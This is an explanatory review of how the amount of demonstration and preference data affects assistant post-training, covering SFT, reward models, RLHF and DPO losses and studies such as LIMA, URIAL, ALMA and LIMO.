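# Returns to scale of demonstration and preference data in assistant training

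## Demonstrations, comparisons and how their returns are measured

Developers build AI assistants in two stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant. Much of it uses demonstrations, which pair a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate, and comparisons, which contain a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. Developers have used very different amounts of both. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, trained an assistant on 1,000 demonstrations, while Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used 939,344. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used about 15 million comparisons to train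 models that judge answers. Does the millionth example still improve an assistant, or does most of the improvement come from the first thousand?

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that alignment (training it to behave as users want) mainly selects a style and format. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" lack precise definitions.

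### From a prompt to a training signal

Take the prompt "How do I start running?", which comes from Dolly, an open set of 15,000 demonstrations. The answer paired with it recommends comfortable shoes, an achievable goal such as a 5K race, and a gradual move from walking to jogging. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to predict that answer token by token, by minimizing this loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

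Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before that token, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the dataset $D$. A term is zero when the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

The formula gives no credit for an equally good answer that nobody wrote down. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. SFT leaves that model with only the strategies that the demonstrations support best, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that is valid on the training problems.

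The prompt about running can also be used to collect a comparison. Suppose the fine-tuned model produces two answers, one with the gradual plan and one that has a beginner run ten kilometers on the first day, and a labeler marks the gradual plan as better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and make such judgments for OpenAI's InstructGPT. That project established the usual order of demonstrations, then comparisons, then reinforcement learning. A model can also judge the answers, as when Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o rate them. Their labels are therefore synthetic data, meaning prompts, answers or labels that a model produces.

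Developers use comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model converts two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the answer $y_w$ to the answer $y_l$:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference between the scores counts. Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that the judge picks the first answer, and so do scores of 12 and 11. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, trains on the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the labeler actually made:

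$$L_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, the loss is 0.31 when the labeler chose the higher-scored answer and 1.31 when they chose the lower-scored one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy, meaning the assistant itself, to write answers that score well:

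$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it trained on, and a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Best-of-N sampling uses the same reward model without further training of the policy. The developer draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

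Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to drop the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving that equation for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so this last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

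$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the policy's implied reward, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the reference model's. Training on this loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. An extra comparison changes the policy directly under DPO, but under RLHF it helps only if it improves the reward model and the better scores then lead to better answers from the policy.

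### The shape of a data curve

Returns to scale here are the change in a performance measure when the number of training examples grows by some factor. A data curve plots the measure against the number of examples, with other settings held fixed. Holding them all fixed is harder than it looks. For example, in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained for three passes over every dataset, so the number of model updates also grew with dataset size, from about 150 for 100 examples to about 1,400 for 7,500.

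Their curves fit a power law, $P = aD^{1/b}$, where $P$ is the score in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. Multiplying the data by ten multiplies the score by $10^{1/b}$. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one instruction-following dataset, $b = 10$, so ten times the data multiplies the score by about 1.26, raising a score of 40% to about 50%. Doubling the score would take $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the data. The other fits range from $b \approx 5$, where ten times the data multiplies the score by about 1.59, to $b \approx 23$, where it multiplies the score by about 1.1.

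A logarithmic curve, $P = c + k\log_{10} D$, rises by the same number of percentage points with every tenfold increase in data. On a plateau, more data adds almost nothing. The invented scores below show how far the data can grow while the three shapes still look alike.

| Demonstrations | Power law, b = 10 | Logarithmic | Plateau near 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10,000 | 50.4% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
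| 100,000 | 63.4% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 79.8% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 10,000,000 | 100.5% | 81.6% | 54.9% |

An experiment that stops at 10,000 examples could not distinguish these curves, and most of the datasets that Raghavendra and colleagues used stop there or earlier. Longer curves can also be ambiguous. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the share of software problems that a coding agent resolved rose from 6.2% to 57.8% as its demonstrations grew from zero to 60,000. The paper describes the growth as logarithmic, with a plateau starting beyond 48,000. But 60,000 is only 1.25 times 48,000, which on a logarithmic scale is about a tenth of a tenfold increase, so a logarithmic curve with no plateau would also rise little over that range.

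The last row of the table shows why no power law of this kind can hold all the way to 100% accuracy. The formula has no upper limit, so the fit for Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics, which gives 62% at 7,500 examples, would pass 100% near 280,000. The real curve must flatten before then. The fit describes the range tested in the experiment and is a poor guide to what would happen with a million examples.

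Other formulas build in the ceiling. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fit a power law to the negative logarithm of accuracy, $-\log Q = A/C^{\alpha}$. This keeps accuracy $Q$ between 0 and 1 and makes it follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Their $C$ is pretraining compute, so studies of post-training data can borrow the formula but not the fitted values.

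Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, show how much the choice of formula can matter. They fitted two curves to the first half of a long reinforcement learning run on mathematics problems. A power law that approaches a ceiling predicted an eventual success rate of 100%, while an S-curve predicted 64.5%, and the run leveled off near 65%. The run used increasing computing time for repeated passes over one set of prompts.

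### What counts as an example

Papers report the size of their datasets in different units. Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 with comparisons, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, which needed no human labels. For each comparison prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons, and the same dataset can be reported as 33,000 prompts or as between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The number of comparisons overstates how much information the dataset contains. When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it learned the peculiarities of its training pairs and did worse on new ones. Lambert and colleagues found something similar with DPO, where 383,000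 pairs built from 64,000 unique prompts worked about as well as 64,000 pairs from the same prompts.

Demonstrations can also be counted in tokens. The 1,000 demonstrations of Zhou and colleagues contain roughly 750,000 tokens. Articles from the how-to site wikiHow make up a fifth of the examples but nearly half of the tokens, because their answers average 1,811 tokens, compared with 92 for the source with the shortest answers. How the software averages the loss determines how much weight long answers get in training. If one answer has 100 tokens and another has 900, averaging over tokens gives the longer answer 90% of the weight, while averaging over examples gives it half. Lambert and colleagues found that this difference had caused a gap between models trained with different software, and chose to weight every token equally.

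Training runs also differ in the number of passes they make over the data, called epochs. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations for 16 epochs and Lambert and colleagues for two, while Wang and colleagues used each comparison once. The 13,000 InstructGPT demonstrations therefore passed through the model about 208,000 times. Labels also differ in meaning. In one dataset, a label is a contractor's considered ranking, while in the forum data of Wang and colleagues it shows that one reply had more net votes than another. The ratio between two reports' totals is therefore a poor guide to which assistant learned from more data.

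### Measures of performance

Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, human or model, prefers one model's answer to another's. It depends on the opponent: labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 on 85% of prompts, and to GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt on 71%. It also depends on what the judge notices. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 general chat demonstrations and another on 1,000 mathematics demonstrations, then tested both on the same grade-school math problems. The chat copy solved 14.7% and the mathematics copy 46.5%, but GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the chat copy's answers on 84.4% of the problems and the mathematics copy's on 0.24%.

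Benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions that a model answers correctly, avoids that problem but has others. Some coding scores count a task as solved if any of ten attempts works. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so Krajewski and colleagues rescale such scores to set chance performance at zero. A rise from 40% to 50% then becomes a rise from 0.20 to 0.33, which increases the relative gain from a quarter to two thirds. An exponent fitted to raw scores will therefore not match one fitted to rescaled scores.

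The basic measure of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons held out of training, meaning how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Chance is 50%, and disagreement among people limits how high accuracy can usefully go. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on their judgments predicted those labelers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the preferences of labelers left out of training with 69.6% accuracy.

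Test loss is a training loss, such as the SFT or Bradley-Terry formula above, computed on held-out data. It reflects small changes in probability, so its curves are often smoother than accuracy curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that loss can follow a clean power law while individual tasks improve, stall or get worse. In post-training, loss and performance can even move in opposite directions. The InstructGPT models' loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one epoch, but training for more epochs produced answers that people liked better.

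Measuring refusal requires two rates. The violation rate is the share of test prompts, usually ones that invite harm, on which the answer breaks the developer's safety rules. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines. Both are needed because an assistant that declines everything has a violation rate of zero but is useless. The training labels may also reflect different priorities from the test. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. More data collected under the training instructions would therefore not necessarily raise the evaluation score.

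## What about a thousand demonstrations can do

Zhou and colleagues tested the superficial alignment hypothesis with a small, carefully chosen dataset. Their base model was LLaMA 65B, which Meta had pretrained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, including text from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The thousand demonstrations added about one token for every two million pretraining tokens. The team named the assistant LIMA and gave it no preference training.

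Four hundred of the demonstrations came from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum where people write short fiction. Another 50 came from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks, and the authors wrote the last 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in the single style of a helpful assistant. For example, they took only top answers from Stack Exchange that scored at least 10, were 1,200 to 4,096 characters long and weren't written in the first person.

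### LIMA and its rivals

The test compared LIMA with five other models on 300 prompts, 230 from a second group of the authors and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer beside another model's and either chose the better one or marked neither as significantly better. GPT-4 then judged the answers under the same instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were leading assistants of April 2023. DaVinci003 was an earlier OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Alpaca 65B was LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 demonstrations written by an OpenAI model.

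| Rival | People: LIMA wins | Tie | LIMA loses | GPT-4 as judge: LIMA wins | Tie | LIMA loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 27% | 26% | 47% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 14% | 23% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 19% | 15% | 66% |

Zhou and colleagues reported that LIMA's answers were equivalent to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43% of cases. LIMA won 18% of the comparisons, tied 25% and lost 57%. With 300 prompts, the sampling error on the 43% figure is about six points either way.

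Only the comparison with Alpaca 65B holds the base model fixed. In that comparison, LIMA won twice as often as it lost, with 1,000 training examples to Alpaca's 52,000. The two datasets also differ in who wrote the answers and how well, so the result shows that a small set of good examples can beat a large set of mediocre ones, but not how 52,000 examples of LIMA's quality would have performed. The losses to GPT-4 and Claude are harder to interpret because those assistants had different base models and far more post-training.

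The authors also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half as excellent, found that another 38% met the prompt's requirements, and failed 12%. Most of these prompts resembled something in the training data. On 20 prompts that did not, four answers (20%) failed. The authors disclosed that the people who wrote the training prompts had been in close contact with those who wrote the test prompts, which may have made the two sets more alike.

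LIMA was weaker on safety. Its training set contained 13 harmful or hostile prompts with answers that fully or partly refused. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit. When asked what to slip into a barking dog's food, it recommended a drug and explained how to give it. The authors acknowledged that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample could often produce a weak answer, and that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

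"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" presents these results as strong support for its hypothesis. The model could write a recipe for shakshuka or a comedy routine about an electricity company, and a thousand examples are too few to have taught it the facts involved, so the claim that its knowledge came from pretraining is persuasive. The claim that post-training adds little beyond style and format is less clear and rests on a set of smaller experiments.

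### What additional examples contributed

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had GPT-3.5 grade the helpfulness of each resulting model's answers from 1 to 6. With 2,000 training examples from each source, the model scored 3.83 when trained on filtered Stack Exchange data, 3.33 on unfiltered Stack Exchange data, and 3.49 on wikiHow data. WikiHow's answers are good, but its prompts are all "how to" questions. The researchers attributed its lower score relative to filtered Stack Exchange to this lack of variety, though they noted that the two sites differ in other ways too. The score stayed flat when they increased the filtered Stack Exchange set from 2,000 examples to 32,000.

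Adding a few examples of a kind missing from the training data had a much larger effect. LIMA's data contained no conversations with more than one exchange, and in six of ten live chats the model failed to follow the prompt within three turns. After the team added 30 dialogues and retrained it, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In an earlier trial, adding six examples with formatting requirements, such as a product page with set headings, was enough for LIMA to lay out a marketing plan, although none of its data included one. Both tests were small, but they fit the idea that the base model could already do these things and needed examples of when to do them.

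The flat curve is narrow evidence, because all 32,000 examples came from one source and the experiment used one small model. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and its instructions reserved a 5 for answers that were clear, complete and insightful but poorly organized, and a 6 for answers that added headings, bullet points or numbered lists. The top of the scale therefore rewards format, which a model could learn from the first 2,000 examples. The experiment also included no check of whether the answers were correct.

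Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed that such ratings can be a poor guide to accuracy. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better. More data did not raise the ratings much. Training also lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 20% to 15%.

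Style explains much of the gap. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time. The imitation model did so 50% of the time after training on 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million, close to ChatGPT's own rate of 83% on a second try. In one example, the imitation model's explanation of two reinforcement learning methods had the same layout and confident tone as ChatGPT's but was wrong throughout.

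More data could still improve accuracy when it covered the skill being tested. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 20% to 27%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. The researchers agreed with the LIMA team that ability comes mainly from pretraining, and found that a larger base model helped more than additional imitation data. But their results suggest that high ratings are weak evidence that a lightly trained assistant is nearly as capable as the one it resembles.

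Judges' preference for longer answers raises a similar worry. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected the 1,000 Alpaca demonstrations with the longest answers, without careful curation. Their main base model was Llama 2 7B, pretrained by Meta on about 2 trillion tokens. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on these 1,000 demonstrations on 72.4% of prompts, and the model trained on all 52,000 on 15.2%. Against the same base model trained on LIMA's data, the model trained on the longest answers won 46.3% of the time and lost 28.3%.

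One test of whether GPT-4 was just rewarding length kept the rival trained on all of Alpaca from ending its answers early. Answers then averaged 199 and 202 tokens, and the model trained on the longest answers still won 66.3% to 17.4%. People told to ignore length also preferred it to that rival in 71.0% of 425 judgments. But length is an imperfect guide to good data. LIMA's training answers are about twice as long as the ones selected from Alpaca, and with the larger Llama 2 13B as the base model, the model trained on LIMA's data did better.

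AlpacaEval 2.0 measures win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 2 7B scored 3.16% when trained on the 1,000 longest answers, compared with 2.74% when trained on all of Alpaca. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the answers to improve their structure and detail, the score rose to 6.00%, above the 4.96% of Meta's own chat version, which was trained on 27,000 demonstrations and about 3 million comparisons. A thousand examples could thus outperform a much larger training effort on this benchmark, but every one of these models lost to GPT-4 Turbo more than nine times in ten. Zhao and colleagues did not test safety.

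### Three examples and no training

If demonstrations mainly select a style, a few of them in the prompt might have the same effect without training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried this with a method called URIAL. They put general instructions and three examples, 1,011 tokens in total, before each user's question and left the base model's parameters unchanged. The example answers engaged with the question, gave details in an orderly way and closed with a summary. In one example, the question was about torturing a friend who had stolen money, and the answer explained the ethical problem and gave constructive advice.

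GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated answers to 1,000 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5 for six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for the version its developer had fine-tuned. Llama 2 70B scored 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for Meta's chat version. The weaker Llama 2 7B scored 4.33 with URIAL, below its chat version's 4.47. It scored only 3.18 with plainly worded examples, so much of URIAL's benefit came from the style of its examples and the added instructions.

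Lin and colleagues also measured how much post-training changes a model's word choice. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B write answers, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the text before it. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the differences were in words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

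These percentages support the superficial alignment hypothesis less than they seem to. At every position, the base model was continuing text the chat model had written, so the test does not show that the base model would have reached the same answer alone. Some tokens also matter more than others, since a single "cannot" near the start can turn an answer into a refusal. The authors themselves recommended further training for coding, mathematics and agents.

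Later tests found a larger gap. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. On Llama 2 70B, URIAL scored 7.11, almost level with the 7.20 of Meta's post-trained version. On Llama 3 70B it scored 6.40, compared with 8.74 for the official version, and on the base model of GPT-4 it scored 6.50, compared with 8.99. Base models had improved between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but full post-training also added more to them.

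Much of the shortfall was in the second turn, where GPT-4's base model scored 5.04, down from 7.96 in the first. URIAL's examples had only one turn each. Extending them to two turns raised the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the official version's 7.73. Some of the improvement credited to the examples also came from the settings for generating text. Under URIAL's settings, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first turns without examples, compared with about 7.0 with them.

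The same study compared putting examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on them, using between 3 and 4,000 examples. With high-quality data, the two approaches were nearly equal on first turns, but fine-tuning was clearly better on second turns. Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30.

### Later results with stronger base models

In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) tested how far a few thousand labels could go if the model produced the rest of its training data. They used Llama 3 8B, which Meta had pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the number used for LLaMA 65B. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 demonstrations from an open dataset and trained a separate judge from the same base model on 4,000 human ratings of answers.

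The team then ran ten rounds of training on self-generated data. In each round, the judge picked the best of 200 candidate answers (best-of-N sampling) to each of 50,000 prompts that the base model had written. The team then fine-tuned the base model afresh on the original 5,000 demonstrations plus all the answers picked so far.

GPT-4o gave the final model an average score of 8.22 across five sets of chat prompts. It gave 8.25 to Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's own assistant, whose training used millions of human annotations. Most of the improvement came from the initial 5,000 demonstrations, which raised the score from 4.00, for the base model with three examples in its prompt, to 7.94. That closed about 93% of the gap to Meta's version, and the ten rounds that followed added another 0.28.

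ALMA shows that a developer can do without most human labels on these benchmarks, but it still used many training examples. The final model was trained on about half a million demonstrations, selected from 100 million answers, and the whole process took about five days on 512 high-end GPUs. Yasunaga and colleagues did not claim to match Meta's model on other kinds of task, and left a fuller study of safety to future work.

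Raghavendra and colleagues found that a thousand general chat demonstrations do little for mathematics. But in *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that a few hundred examples can be enough if they show long, careful reasoning and the model already knows the mathematics. They started with tens of millions of problems, discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that strong reasoning models solved too often, and kept 817. The solutions came from people and from models such as DeepSeek R1, and the team favored solutions that explained the crucial steps and included frequent checks.

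Training on these examples raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 16.5% to 57.1% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The same model reached 50.2% after training on 114,000 solutions from DeepSeek R1 that also covered science, coding and puzzles. Training it on 100,000 solutions from an older mathematics dataset instead lowered its score to 6.5%. The content of the demonstrations mattered far more here than their number. In a separate test with 500 problems, replacing the weakest solutions with the best ones raised the AIME score by about 15 points.

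The count of 817 demonstrations excludes much earlier work. Alibaba had pretrained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens and had already post-trained the version that Ye and colleagues used. Stronger reasoning models helped select the problems and write the solutions. The AIME also has few problems, which makes the score imprecise. The project's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), gives a lower score of 44.6% on the 2025 contest.

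To test how much depended on the starting model, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and parameter count as its successor but weaker pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on the 2024 AIME, 47 points below the newer model. Ye and colleagues credited the difference to pretraining, but Alibaba had already post-trained both models, so some of the difference may have come from that stage.

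## Which skills keep improving with more demonstrations

LIMA's flat curve came from a judge's ratings of chat answers, so it doesn't show how skills with checkable answers respond to more demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models on growing portions of five datasets and tested each model on the matching skill. For math, they trained and tested on grade-school problems from GSM8K. For multihop reasoning, they used SubQA, whose questions take two steps, such as working out which actress played a certain film role and then which government post she held. For coding, they trained on StarCoder Self-Align, a synthetic dataset, and tested on HumanEval+, whose Python problems come with automatic tests. For instruction following, they trained on either Dolly or Conifer, a set of dialogues in which the user's requirements get harder with each turn, and tested on IFEval, whose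 prompts set requirements that a program can check.

The smaller models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Every run started from the base model and used 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples, as far as the dataset's size allowed. This table shows the factor by which the score changes with ten times the data, calculated from the fitted power laws.

| Training data and its full size | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
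|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, mathematics (7,500) | 1.52 | 1.59 | 1.35 |
| SubQA, multihop questions (2,700) | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| StarCoder Self-Align, coding (10,000) | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Conifer, instruction following (5,000) | 1.26 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Dolly, instruction following (15,000) | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.12 |

Mathematics has the steepest curves and Dolly some of the shallowest. In the coding row, Llama 2's factor is much higher than Llama 3's because Llama 2 started from a very low score. On the fitted curves, both models gained about seven percentage points in accuracy between 100 and 10,000 examples. Llama 2 rose from about 8% to 14%, and Llama 3 from 33% to 40%.

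The exponents are also less precise than they look. The team fitted Llama 3 8B twice, once with the other small models and once with Llama 3 70B, and for Conifer $b$ was 11.9 in the first fit and 13.5 in the second. The SubQA test has only 100 questions, so a score near 40% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Instruction-following scores were less consistent from one data size to the next than scores on the other tasks.

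A larger base model raised the whole mathematics curve. In the fitted curves, Llama 3 8B rose from 34% with 100 examples to 62% with all 7,500, and Llama 3 70B rose from 53% to 86%. The larger model gained more percentage points but a smaller proportion of its starting score. Raghavendra and colleagues describe the larger models' curves as bending upward. This is true of the gain per tenfold increase in data, but the fitted gain per additional example shrinks in both models. The 70B curves are also based on fewer training runs, because those runs were expensive.

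Close matches between training and test data probably help to explain the steep curves. GSM8K's training and test problems come from one collection, and the base models' pretraining data might have included the test problems. Llama 3 8B showed a similar trend on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation, but this result doesn't show whether the skill extends to other kinds of mathematics. The instruction-following results suggest that the match matters. Dolly's prompts rarely contain the kind of requirements that IFEval tests, whereas Conifer's do, and Conifer produced the steeper curve with a third as many examples. In a further trial that separated the opening turns of Conifer's dialogues from the final turns, scores rose faster with the final turns, which have more requirements and better answers.

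### What the additional examples changed

If post-training mainly teaches format, accuracy should stop improving once the format is right. Every GSM8K demonstration gives a series of sub-questions and answers, then a marker, then the final answer. Raghavendra and colleagues collected Llama 3 8B's wrong answers before training and after training on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full dataset. GPT-4o checked each answer separately for format, reasoning and arithmetic errors.

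Most of the improvement in format came from the first 100 examples. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling after that, and accuracy kept rising. Format and reasoning followed the same pattern on the multihop questions.

The team also reported that total mistakes tracked reasoning errors more closely than format errors. For mathematics, the squared correlations were 0.98 and 0.93, respectively. This adds little, since each correlation rests on four models and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem nearly always contains a reasoning or arithmetic error. The timing is better evidence, because a change in format can't explain improvements that came after the format had settled. The team acknowledges that the models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had.

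GPT-4o's win rates were badly misleading on the mathematics questions, where it preferred the answers of the model trained on LIMA's thousand chat demonstrations even though they were less accurate. On the multihop questions, its preference matched the accuracy results. The model trained on SubQA was right 36% of the time, compared with 21% for the LIMA-trained model, and GPT-4o preferred its answers by 57% to 20%.

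A final experiment tested whether post-training helps a model use facts that weren't in its pretraining data. The researchers wrote up 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends. Each event had a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version trained on 2,700 SubQA examples that contained none of the new events.

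| How the model received the events | Base model, two-step questions | SubQA-trained model, two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the events | 37% | 55% |
| Relevant event placed in the prompt | 34% | 71% |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning prepares a model to absorb new knowledge. Their results support this more clearly for facts in the prompt than for facts learned by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the events added 25 points to the base model's score and 28 to the SubQA-trained model's, so most of the final difference existed before this fine-tuning. Putting the event in the prompt added 22 points for the base model and 44 for the SubQA-trained model. The 2,700 demonstrations seem to have taught a procedure for combining facts, which helped most when the facts were in the prompt.

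### Opposite findings on chat and mathematics

In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (2023), Dong, Yuan and colleagues compared chat directly with mathematics and code. They trained LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on portions of three datasets, ranging from 1/256 of the data to all of it. ShareGPT has 86,060 examples from people's conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots, GSM8K RFT has 110,142 solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and Code Alpaca has 20,022 coding examples.

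Chat ability, as measured by MT-Bench, appeared between 336 and 1,344 examples. The abstract reports a plateau after roughly a thousand examples, but the results section describes a slow, continued rise. Mathematics improved with more data at every model size. However, the 110,142 solutions cover only about 7,500 problems. A quarter of the set already averages more than three solutions per problem, so most examples added beyond that point were new solutions to problems already in the data.

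The evidence on code is weaker than the abstract suggests. With more data, scores rose roughly logarithmically for the 33B model but irregularly for the smaller two. With all the coding data, the 7B model scored 18.4% on HumanEval, the original version of HumanEval+, and the 13B model scored 17.1%. That is a difference of two problems out of 164, so some of the irregularity is probably noise. The 33B model scored 26.8% after training on code and 24.3% after training only on ShareGPT, which contains some code. In smaller trials with a few thousand examples each, more data improved the 7B model's recognition of names in text and its answers to factual questions, while its translation scores were irregular.

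These curves come from training on one skill at a time, but an assistant has to learn the skills together. When Dong and colleagues mixed the three full datasets, the 33B model's coding score fell from 26.8% to 18.9% and its MT-Bench score from 6.63 to 6.07. Its mathematics score dropped only from 57.9% to 56.7%. Mixing mostly helped when they used the smallest portions of each dataset. A curve for a single skill can therefore overstate what the same examples would add to a large, varied training set.

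After training on mathematics and code first and chat afterwards, the 33B model scored 44.2% on mathematics because it had lost part of what it learned in the first stage. Adding 1/256 of the mathematics and code data, about 500 examples, to the chat stage brought the score back to 56.4%, so keeping the skill took far fewer demonstrations than building it.

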